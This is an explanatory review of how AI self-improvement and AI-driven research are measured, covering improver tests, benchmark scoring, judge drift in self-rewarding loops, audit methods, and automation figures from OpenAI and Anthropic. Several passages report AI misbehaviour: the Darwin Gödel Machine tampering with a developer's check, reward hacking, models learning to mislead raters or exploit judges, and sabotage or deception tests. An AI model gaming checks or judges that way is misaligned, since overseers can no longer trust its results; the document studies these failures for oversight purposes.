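In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divided each agent into a part that does the task and a part that revises the code, both of which can change during the search. They evolved these agents on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then froze the revising part and gave it a new task, improving an agent that grades solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

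Their measure, improvement@k, is the gain in test score from the starting agent to the best agent the improver produces in k attempts. With 50 attempts and five runs of each combination, the median gains were:

| Revising part | Part that does the task | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
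| Evolved | Original | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The third row is a matched-improver test. Starting from the same agent as in the first row, the evolved improver made a large gain, while the original made none. This is partly because the evolved improvers had learned to keep records of past results and notes on what to try next. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to the first two jobs made no gain on the new job.

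The size of the gain needs careful interpretation, however, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and the first step was to fix that. An improver that had learned to fix such problems would gain many points quickly. In a longer test of 200 attempts, where the improvers could also revise themselves, the search that began with evolved agents reached 0.64 and the one that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers had a head start, but there is no good evidence that it lasted or grew.

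In a September 2026 study, Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar test on agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², has an inner loop in which a research agent works on problems such as training a model or writing a better algorithm. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite if it raises the average hidden score. An eight-day run produced 99 rewrites. Seven of them set new records, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco had developed over two years scored 0.749.

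The gains carried over to four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. The final version, number 85, matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. It also did less reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the intended job. But version 47 did better than version 85 on two of the four benchmarks, so later versions weren't better at everything.

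The research agent got better at research during this run, but the human-designed agent did all the rewriting, so the run can't show that the research agent also got better at improving agents. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues had version 47 and the human-designed agent each rewrite version 47, in three runs of 50 steps. They call this the "ignition test" because they think self-improvement can speed up only if the new agents are better at improving agents than the agent that made them.

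Version 47 averaged a final score of 0.780, and the human-designed agent averaged 0.782. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40, but the researchers consider three runs too few to draw a conclusion. The main run had also ended near 0.78, so there may have been too little room for higher scores to tell two good improvers apart.

More runs would take a long time. By a common rule of thumb, if the true difference between two improvers equals the standard deviation between runs, you need about sixteen runs of each improver to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the pace of the main run, each run would take around four days.

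### Smaller research problems

A cheaper approach is to have each model improve small pieces of the research process. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) presents a benchmark of 45 such tasks, from choosing training data to making models run faster, which the company Scale released in December 2026. Every model starts from the same working baseline and has the same limit on time and computing, up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Models can test their ideas any number of times, but a hidden test determines the final score. This is close to a matched-improver test, except that the models improve parts of a training process rather than a complete successor.

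The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the model closes:

(result − baseline) / (best possible − baseline)

On one task, the baseline solves 11% of the problems. A model that reaches 74% gains 63 of a possible 89 points, so it closes 71% of the gap. If its changes lowered the result to 2%, it would score about −10%. Each model attempts every task three times, and the headline figure is the average.

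GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. On pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". They report that agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts.

The scores are low partly because 100 means the theoretical best, which may be impossible to reach. Suppose a pre-training task starts with a loss of 3.0, and a score of 100 requires a loss of zero. No model can reach zero, because no model can predict every word of a text. Cutting the loss to 2.8 would close under 7% of the gap, even though researchers might consider it a major advance. The scores are also low because Scale's reviewers admitted only tasks that were still hard for the leading models.

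The conclusion also depends on Yi and Gosai's hypothesis that an AI system has to be proficient at these tasks before it can improve itself recursively. A system that closed only a small part of each gap could still improve itself if each gain made the next one easier, and a single score can't rule that out.

Comparisons between successive models are more informative for this purpose. GPT-6 Astra closed 24.9% of the gap, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a month later, closed 29.7%. Since both started from the same baselines, this is some evidence that the newer model is better at making improvements, at least on short, well-defined problems. Scale plans to keep adding tasks, so later comparisons will need to use the same 45 tasks or rerun the older models.

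## Finding out whether a measure has drifted

Rerunning older models on the same tasks gives comparable scores only if the scoring method hasn't changed. That is easy to ensure when a program measures the result. Much research output can't be measured this way, so laboratories have a language model judge it, and they update that model too. If they train each new judge on work that the old one scored highly, the judge's mistakes can grow with each update, and its scores may rise even if the research isn't getting better.

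### How a judge's bias grows

Suppose the invented laboratory uses a model to score its agents' reports, and this judge gives slightly higher scores to reports that sound confident. The staff train the agents on the highest-scoring reports, so the agents learn to do better research and to sound more confident. The staff then train the next judge with high-scoring reports as examples of good work. Nearly all of these sound confident, so the new judge gives confidence more weight than the old one. The agents learn from the new scores, and the cycle repeats.

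This is proxy drift, a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The laboratory's situation is worse than usual because each new judge also moves the target further in the wrong direction.

Overfitting to a fixed test can look much like drift in a judge, but testing the agents on new questions of the same kind distinguishes the two. Agents that have learned the answers to a particular set of questions do badly on new ones, whereas a drifted judge gives high scores to new work too.

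Reward hacking can happen in a single round, against a judge that never changes. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine once passed one of its developers' checks by interfering with the check instead of fixing the fault. Drift can happen without reward hacking, though hacked results will speed it up if they get into the next judge's training data. Loss of diversity is a separate problem, because the agents may explore fewer and fewer ideas even if the judge assesses every report correctly.

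### A toy model

Suppose a report's score depends on its real quality, Q, and its surface appeal, S:

Score = Q + w·S

The weight w is the judge's bias. In each round the agents divide one unit of effort in proportion to the weights, so 1/(1 + w) goes to quality and w/(1 + w) to appeal. The staff then retrain the judge, and w grows by 20%.

At the start, w is 0.25. The agents add 0.80 to quality and 0.20 to appeal, so the score rises by 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.85. After ten rounds, w is 0.25 × 1.2¹⁰, or about 1.55. The agents now add only 0.39 to quality and 0.61 to appeal, but the score rises by 1.33.

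| Rounds completed | w | Real gain in the next round | Gain according to the current judge | Gain according to a judge frozen at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.07 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 0.39 | 1.33 | 0.54 |

After five rounds, the current judge's figure has hardly changed, although the real gain has fallen by almost a quarter. After ten, research appears to be more than 50% faster than at the start, but it has actually slowed to half its original pace.

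The frozen judge's scores show the slowdown, but they now overstate the real gain by 39%, compared with 6% at the start. This is because the judge slightly favors appealing reports, and the reports have become much more appealing. The staff can also have each new judge score the reports from the first round. The original judge gave those reports 0.85 and the judge after ten rounds gives the same reports 1.11, so the judge must have changed.

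The two judges' figures move apart, which suggests drift. A fall in the frozen judge's figure alone wouldn't prove it, because the research might have become harder, which would lower both figures.

The model assumes that appeal is worthless, that any effort put into it is taken away from quality, and that every retraining increases the bias by the same proportion. If w stayed at 0.25, the judge would overstate every gain by the same 6%, and comparisons over time would be sound. If the staff trained each judge on results they had checked, w might shrink and the real gain would recover. The damage is also smaller if appeal is partly useful, as clear writing is, or if reports can only get so appealing.

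The result also depends on how the agents divide their effort. If they maximised the score exactly, they would put all their effort into quality while w was below 1 and all of it into appeal once w was above 1. The real gain would be 1.00 for eight rounds and then drop to zero.

This model may be too optimistic, because quality never falls in it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites research by Gao and colleagues, who found that if you optimise hard enough against a learned measure of quality, true quality peaks and then declines.

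### Answer keys that get worse

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training loop that uses no outside questions or answers. It starts with two copies of one language model, a "Challenger" and a "Solver". The Challenger writes mathematics problems and earns the most reward for problems on which the Solver gives its most common answer about half the time. The Solver tries each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the answer key. The researchers keep the problem if three to seven attempts match the key, then train the Solver to give that answer.

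The Solver's own majority vote therefore decides which answers count as correct. To check those votes, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 200 problems from each of the first three rounds and treated its answers as correct. The majority vote matched GPT-4o's answers 79% of the time in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The problems also got harder, so the drop isn't purely a growing bias. The first-round Solver got 59% of the first round's problems right but only 47% of the third round's.

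A second analysis covered four rounds, with Gemini in place of GPT-4o. It also tested a version in which a single model played both roles:

| Round | Key correct, two models | Mathematics score, two models | Key correct, one model | Mathematics score, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.06 | 63.4% | 47.31 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.44 | 46.6% | 46.95 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.12 | 32.6% | 45.57 |
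| 4 | 42.2% | 46.52 | 33.8% | 43.89 |

With two models, the score on outside benchmarks rose for three rounds while the answer key got steadily worse. The score then dropped, but stayed above the original model's 42.57. An early rise on a benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop's own signal is reliable. With one model in both roles, the key was worse in every round and the score fell from the first round, which Huang and colleagues suspect was due to overconfidence.

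For the third round, one of the two analyses found that the key was right 63% of the time and the other found 48.8%. Both found a steady decline, but its size depends on the sample and on which model supplies the reference answers.

Errors in the key don't fully explain why performance eventually fell. A much smaller model began to decline when its key was still 70.6% correct, while the model in the table improved with a key that was less than half correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained only on their own output may also lose diversity or amplify their own biases. Diversity mattered in this loop, since removing the penalty for writing repetitive problems lowered the final mathematics score from 49.07 to 45.76.

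### Judges that grow more generous

In self-rewarding training, a model answers a question several times, scores its own answers, and learns to prefer the highest-scoring ones. Judges tend to favour long answers, so the answers can get longer every round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reduces this by choosing the shortest answer among those with nearly equal scores. It also gives the model a third role, comparing pairs of its own judgments so that it can learn to judge better.

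This third role developed biases of its own. After one round of training, the model preferred the judgment with the higher score 97.68% of the time, up from 63.04%. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the one it saw first 87.75% of the time, up from 47.79%.

As a result, the judge gave higher scores to answers of the same quality. The researchers had it score answers from the original, unchanged model, the reverse of the test in the toy model. After two rounds of training, its average score for these answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. A laboratory that tracked its judge's average score would have recorded a large improvement even though the answers were no better.

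Yet over four rounds of training, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on one set of answer pairs rose from 51.5% to 57.4%. Its agreement with human rankings also improved, but the improvement didn't last into the later rounds. A judge can get better at ranking answers while its scores become useless for comparisons over time, because raising every score equally doesn't change which answer wins.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's confidence makes its mistakes worse when the majority answer earns the reward. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times. Six attempts give the same wrong answer, one gives a different wrong answer, and one is right. The six matching attempts are rewarded and the right one isn't, so seven of the eight rewards are incorrect. If the model had been just as confident of the right answer, every reward would have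 been correct. The reward is therefore least accurate when the model is most confidently wrong, and training then makes the model more confident in its wrong answer.

Tan and colleagues also ran arithmetic experiments in which they controlled the errors in the reward. For the same total error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. In real self-rewarding loops, the errors tended to drift toward rewarding wrong answers.

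### More convincing mistakes

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's verdicts departed from the truth. A small Qwen model answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers, and was then trained on its verdicts. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. The correct answers served as a hidden anchor, kept out of every prompt and out of the training.

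After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at only about 20%. Part of the rise might have come from the judge becoming more lenient, so Zhou tested the original judge, frozen before training. It accepted 65% of the model's wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after, which means the mistakes themselves had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

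Zhou also derives a limit on the gap. If a is the true accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m is the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

When a model is right 20% of the time, the gap can be at most 80 points, and the observed gap was 73.5. A similar model that could reason before answering was right 84% of the time, and its gap was only 8.6 points. Drift can therefore be largest where a system is usually wrong. This may well be the case in automated research, since most of the improvements that agents claimed in the study by Shi and colleagues weren't real.

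Selection can produce the gap without any training. In a programming test, Zhou had a model write up to sixteen solutions to each problem and let a judge choose one. With one solution per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share of chosen solutions that passed the hidden tests. The gap grew to 59 points with sixteen solutions, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

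The drift isn't inevitable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, two of five runs didn't show the inflation. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), a model labels mathematics problems from an existing set, and its labels became more accurate over three rounds. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports a self-training loop for geospatial reasoning whose accuracy on a held-out test rose from 63.19% to 71.29% over six rounds. The gains were levelling off by the sixth round, but they continued in a further experiment with a growing pool of data. These loops improved on problems whose correct answers the researchers could check, so they are weaker evidence about research judgement.

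### Which signals are hardest to corrupt

Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that a self-improving system can use, from the most reliable to the least. The examples here are from AI research:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker confirms that an algorithm is correct | Few research questions can be stated formally |
| Execution | The code runs and passes its tests | Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that the result is right, and systems eventually game a fixed test |
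| Learned judge | A language model scores a report | The judge is limited by its own competence, and agents can learn what it rewards |
| Intrinsic signal | The agent is confident, or its answers agree with one another | This is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game |

Chen, Wang and Qu find that systems with more reliable signals have generally improved themselves more, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. R-Zero used the weakest kind of signal, so its decline fits this pattern. They also describe *The Mirror Loop*, a study in which models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again. Nobody has established how much outside information a loop needs to keep improving.

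How a laboratory uses a judge can matter as much as the judge's place in the ranking. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, it accepted only 1.2%. The judge could already solve most of the problems, but seeing a plausible answer had swayed its verdict.

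Having the judge answer first only works if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming test, it helped the larger judges but made the smallest one slightly worse. It also works best when two answers either match or don't, and Zhou leaves open-ended work for future research. A laboratory could similarly have the judge list the experiments a claim would need before reading the agents' report, but nobody knows yet whether this would work as well.

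### When every measure looks healthy

Chen, Wang and Qu describe four ways self-improvement can fail. In a self-confirming loop, the system and its judge share the same mistakes, so the judge approves them. In model collapse, a model trained repeatedly on its own output loses the rarer kinds of data and degenerates. In diversity collapse, the tasks narrow to the few kinds that earn a reward. In frame lock-in, the system keeps improving at a goal that is no longer worth pursuing.

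They argue that the loop's own data can reveal all of these except frame lock-in. That seems too optimistic about self-confirming loops. In Zhou's experiment, the loop's main measure was the judge's acceptance rate, which looked like success, and only a set of hidden answers exposed the mistakes.

Frame lock-in is even harder to detect, because the judge may be accurate, the results real and the ideas varied. Suppose the laboratory's agents keep cutting the cost of training its standard model, but nobody builds that type of model any more. Better judges and larger hidden tests would not reveal the problem, because the cost really is falling.

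A medical trial shows how serious this can be. Moskowitz's *The Immortal Killifish Problem* describes two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Patients with more of these heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. The trial enrolled only patients in whom the drugs had already suppressed the irregular heartbeats. After an average of ten months, 43 patients on the drugs had died from heart-rhythm problems, compared with 16 on a placebo. The count of irregular heartbeats hadn't drifted and was probably quite accurate, but doctors were wrong to assume that lowering it would save lives. The researchers discovered this only because they also counted deaths.

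The laboratory's equivalent would be to test periodically whether its gains carry over to the larger goal. It could train a model it intends to use, once with the year's improvements and once without, and see whether the improved version is more useful. This is expensive, and people still have to decide what counts as useful.

### Checks and what they miss

A frozen judge is the easiest check to run, as long as the staff use it only as a fixed reference point. It won't reveal any bias it had at the start, and agents can learn to produce work that it overrates, as happened with Zhou's frozen judge. It can also go out of date even if nobody is optimising against it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that comes to agree less with people's intended standards because the cases it judges have changed. For example, a judge that did well on reports about code might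 do badly once the agents start writing about training data. *PromptOps* proposes using accumulated feedback to update the judge's instructions, but this creates a new judge, so the staff should keep running the frozen one alongside it for a while.

Hidden tests avoid this reliance on a judge's opinion, but they become less reliable with use. Suppose twenty versions are equally good and would each get half of all possible tasks right. On a hidden test of 100 tasks, the best of the twenty will typically score about 59% by luck alone. If the staff choose that version because of its score, they will record a nine-point improvement that doesn't exist. With 1,000 tasks, the false gain would be about three points. The staff can slow this decline in reliability by running the test only on fixed dates and telling the agents nothing about the results.

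One automated system used an outside score to detect its own drift. Chen, Wang and Qu describe A-Evolve-Training, which ran the later stages of a model's training for several weeks without human help. Partway through, it noticed that some candidates were setting records on its internal measure without improving on an external target, and it began to treat such records as evidence against a candidate. This is encouraging, but the system was then using the external target to guide its search, so only another test could have served as an anchor. Hidden tests also miss anything their designers left out, and relying on them assumes that agents try as hard on the test as they do elsewhere.

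People can audit work that has no right answer by reading a sample of reports. The sample has to be random and include rejected reports, because the highest-scoring reports best suit the judge's bias. If 10% of reports are seriously wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Auditors would need to read far more, about 200 reports in each period, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20% at the usual significance level.

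Convincing work can mislead auditors as well as models. Zhou cites earlier research in which training on human ratings taught models to mislead the people rating them. Auditors' standards may also change, as METR warns software maintainers' standards may. The staff could mix a few old reports into each new sample, without saying which they are, and check whether they still get the same marks. This would reveal a general change in strictness, but not a weakness the auditors had from the start.

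Using several measures helps only if they fail for different reasons. Zhou assembled a panel of judges from three model families and accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel still passed 55% of the trained model's wrong answers in the best of three runs, and 65% on average. When the panel's verdict became the training reward, the share it passed rose from 41% to 73%. Similarly, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to produce adversarial outputs, designed to exploit a judge. Such outputs scored well with a separate "gold-standard" judge and on Arena-Hard, a common benchmark graded by language models.

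Tan and colleagues had more success with a group of models. Their method did 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method they compared it with, and came within 3.6% of training on correct answers. This is probably because each model solved the problem itself before the answers were pooled, whereas Zhou's panel rated an existing answer. The laboratory would do better to combine a judge's score, a measured training cost and a repeat of the experiment by another team than to have three language models read the same report. Even those three checks could miss frame lock-in if they all served the same outdated goal.

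### Replacing a worn anchor

Every anchor eventually needs replacing, so the staff should write a rule for when to replace one before they see any results they might want to keep. They might retire a hidden test once a version scores above 90% on it, once any of its tasks turns up in training data, or after twelve uses. They might also retire a frozen judge if it disagrees with the auditors on more than 15% of a random sample. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but without a rule the staff would be tempted to drop an anchor when its results are disappointing.

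Moskowitz suggests two kinds of audit that would fit such a rule. Scheduled audits take place even when everything looks fine, and triggered audits follow a warning sign, such as a plateau or a loss of diversity. He also recommends that different parties propose, evaluate and approve any change to an evaluator. In the laboratory, agents could then suggest tasks for a new test but not decide which ones to use.

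The old and new anchors should overlap. Suppose three frozen versions score 60, 65 and 70 on the old test and 30, 40 and 50 on the new one. In this range, one point on the old test corresponds to two on the new one. A later version's score of 60 on the new test would then be equivalent to 75 on the old one, provided the same relationship holds beyond the range where the staff used both tests. Errors build up with successive replacements. If each replacement adds an independent error of two points, a comparison across four replacements has an error of about four points.

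*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small set of human examples, which it calls anchors, to the R-Zero loop. They guide the Challenger and supply some of the Solver's training problems. These anchors may help to prevent drift, but they can't show whether it has happened because they are part of the training. A laboratory that pays experts to write 500 problems should decide at the start how many to train on and how many to reserve for detecting drift.

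## Measuring how much of the research AI does

The checks described so far apply to particular results, judges or system versions. A company with hundreds of researchers and thousands of running agents also needs to know how much of its research the agents do. Most of the evidence is in ordinary company records, such as payrolls, access settings and code repositories, and outsiders see only what the company publishes.

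Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this purpose. Some track how far automation has gone. Others track what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They group the metrics by how a company would gather the data:

| Source of data | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
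| Experiments | Scores on tests of AI research tasks | Real research takes longer and has vaguer goals |
| Experiments | Scores of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks | Human participants differ from study to study |
| Experiments | How often the company's checks catch a model that staff have told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether a model would try this unprompted |
| Experiments | Tests for deception, sabotage and cheating | Models may recognise the tests |
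| Experiments | Yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score | Doesn't show what caused the fall |
| Surveys | Staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Subjective |
| Surveys | AI's role in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Staff may play it down |
| Daily work | How researchers spend their time | Misses thinking away from the screen |
| Daily work | Defects in AI-generated work | Includes only the defects that somebody finds |
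| Daily work | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Systems may hide them |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Hiring also depends on funding and strategy |
| Organisation | How the company divides its computing between activities | Also depends on customer demand |
| Organisation | Computing's share of research spending | Also depends on chip prices |
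| Organisation | What AI systems may do without approval | Practice may differ from the rules |

Many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. Scores on research tasks can give earlier warning, but it is hard to work out from a score how much real work a model will take over.

### Time, spending, defects and permissions

To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort on-screen activity into categories, such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing agents' work. If researchers moved from writing code to directing agents and checking their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. Review hours alone can be misleading, though. If the invented laboratory's staff doubled their reviewing from four hours a week to eight while agents increased the amount of code eightfold, each line would get a quarter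 of the review time it used to.

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing:

capital share = 100 × (computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending)

If the laboratory spends $60 million on computing, $30 million on staff and $10 million on everything else, its capital share is 60%. Replacing staff with agents would raise the share, because agents run on computing. But if the price of computing doubled and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 75% without any new automation. One unusually large training run would also raise it. The metric is easy to collect because companies already keep the accounts, but it is more informative when spending on running agents is reported separately from spending on training models.

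To measure defects, Chan and colleagues propose randomly sampling the agents' code, analyses and logs. The company would record how people reviewed each item, what defects they found, how serious these were and when they came to light. The timing matters because the recorded defect rate can fall when review gets worse. Suppose agents make 1,000 changes a month, 100 of them have a serious defect, and reviewers catch 80. A year later the agents make 5,000 changes a month, 500 have a serious defect, and the overstretched reviewers catch 300. The recorded defect rate has fallen from 8% to 6%, but the number of defects that reviewers miss has risen from 20 to 200. The company would notice this only if it also tracked the defects that turn up later.

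A company can estimate how many defects it is missing by having two people review the same sample separately. If one finds 40 defects, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten remain. The true number is probably higher, because both reviewers are likely to miss subtle defects.

A permission list sets out which actions agents may take and what approval each one needs. The actions might include changing production code, starting a training run or releasing a model. Companies that use agents must already make these decisions, so writing them down takes little extra work. But the list doesn't show how carefully people review requests, and a manager could follow the rule while approving 300 a day without giving any of them much thought.

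### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one agent-workday, so four agents running side by side for two hours make one. The research organisation includes managers and infrastructure staff as well as scientists. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), in November. Agent use had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day by October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

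Running time measures activity regardless of its quality. An agent that spends a day on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in a day, and a new model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the total.

Other measures of activity have grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found from usage logs that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, values the median researcher's usage at more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, based on the API prices that outside customers pay. This roughly fourfold rise in usage does not mean that OpenAI's research sped up fourfold in those two months.

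Success rates are closer to what matters. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes that these time bands are estimates of human effort. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as successful in that analysis.

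The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so the improvement may come partly from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. This could have a large effect, because success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. At those rates, if a quarter of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time. Reversing the proportions would raise the success rate to 65.5%, even though the agents were no better at either task. The change in mix could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, since researchers may delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI could separate changes in the agents' ability from changes in the mix by calculating both months' success rates with the same mix of tasks.

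Anthropic's best-known figures are about code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives 2021–2025 as the baseline for the eightfold rise in code per person, while Kwa gives 2021–2024. The difference matters a little because including 2025 adds some AI-written code to the baseline, which would make the increase look smaller.

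The share of research that AI leads is much lower than the share of code it writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish this share, along with measures of how well people oversee agents and how companies allocate computing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the index used to calculate these figures weights tasks by how long they would take people. Claude supplies some of the ratings used in the index, so the index is vulnerable to the drift that affects other model judges. Anthropic could check for drift by having one frozen version of Claude rate the work from both months.

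### Why more activity may not mean more progress

OpenAI doesn't expect the overall pace of its research to keep up with these figures, because the tasks that agents can't do will increasingly hold up the rest. If agents did nine tenths of the work instantly and people took as long as ever over the last tenth, research could go at most ten times faster, however many agents the company ran. Chan and colleagues point out that automating a final bottleneck like this could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. In this example, the automated share would only rise from 90% to 100%.

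OpenAI's agents still did little work on choosing research directions. When the company sorted its agents' tokens using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of the total. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August, but agents may not account for all of the increase, because the company also had much more computing power than in 2025.

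Some indirect evidence is harder to inflate by running more agents. OpenAI's researchers posted fewer requests for help in one of the main technical support channels. Attendance also fell at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other staffed channel that took over the questions. This is fairly good evidence that agents now do some work that used to take up colleagues' time, though it covers only troubleshooting.

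Interviews can also show where ideas come from. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". The interviews suggest that agents have begun to contribute ideas, but don't show how much those ideas improved the models.

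### From eight times the code to an uplift above two

Anthropic's figure for code can support a conclusion about research if you add some assumptions. Kwa states his assumptions clearly enough for readers to check each one.

He begins by assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, so eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. He also assumes that AI gives no help with anything else, which is deliberately pessimistic. Researchers' output Y then depends on the amount of code, C, and the amount of everything else, N. In the simplest standard model, known as Cobb–Douglas, the relationship is:

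Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If N stays the same and C rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of 8^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people told him seemed reasonable, which gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.83. He is quite uncertain about this share. If it were one third, the uplift would be 2.

The Cobb–Douglas model also fixes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa relaxes this using the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is low, code and other work are like left and right shoes, so more of one is little use without more of the other. When σ is high, they are more like butter and margarine. For each value, he calculates what must have happened for code output to rise eightfold, assuming that researchers divide their time in the best way:

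| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

In the second row, researchers write code 23.3 times as fast but spend only about a third as much time on it, so they produce eight times as much. Extra code is worth less to them, but they have far more time for other work. In the last row, researchers code only 4.2 times as fast but spend almost all their time on it. The two effects nearly cancel, so the uplift hardly changes. This is partly luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen by a factor of about 7.4. The estimate would be much less certain for a company whose output had risen fiftyfold. Kwa considers the first row implausible because Anthropic's researchers surely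 spend more than 3.5% of their time coding. A published breakdown of their time would narrow the range further.

Next, he allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. With settings he considers reasonable, this lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66.

The weakest assumption is the first, that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers who could use AI added about 1.8 times as many lines per task (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy, the eightfold increase is equivalent to a 4.4-fold one, and the estimated uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth, because AI probably already wrote most of the code by late 2025, when code per person had reached 2.5 times the baseline. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the baseline in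 the next quarter and 8 times in the one after.

Agents also write code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's task dependencies and code that redoes a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Researchers may also spend more time producing code because it has become more fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time in the best way for research.

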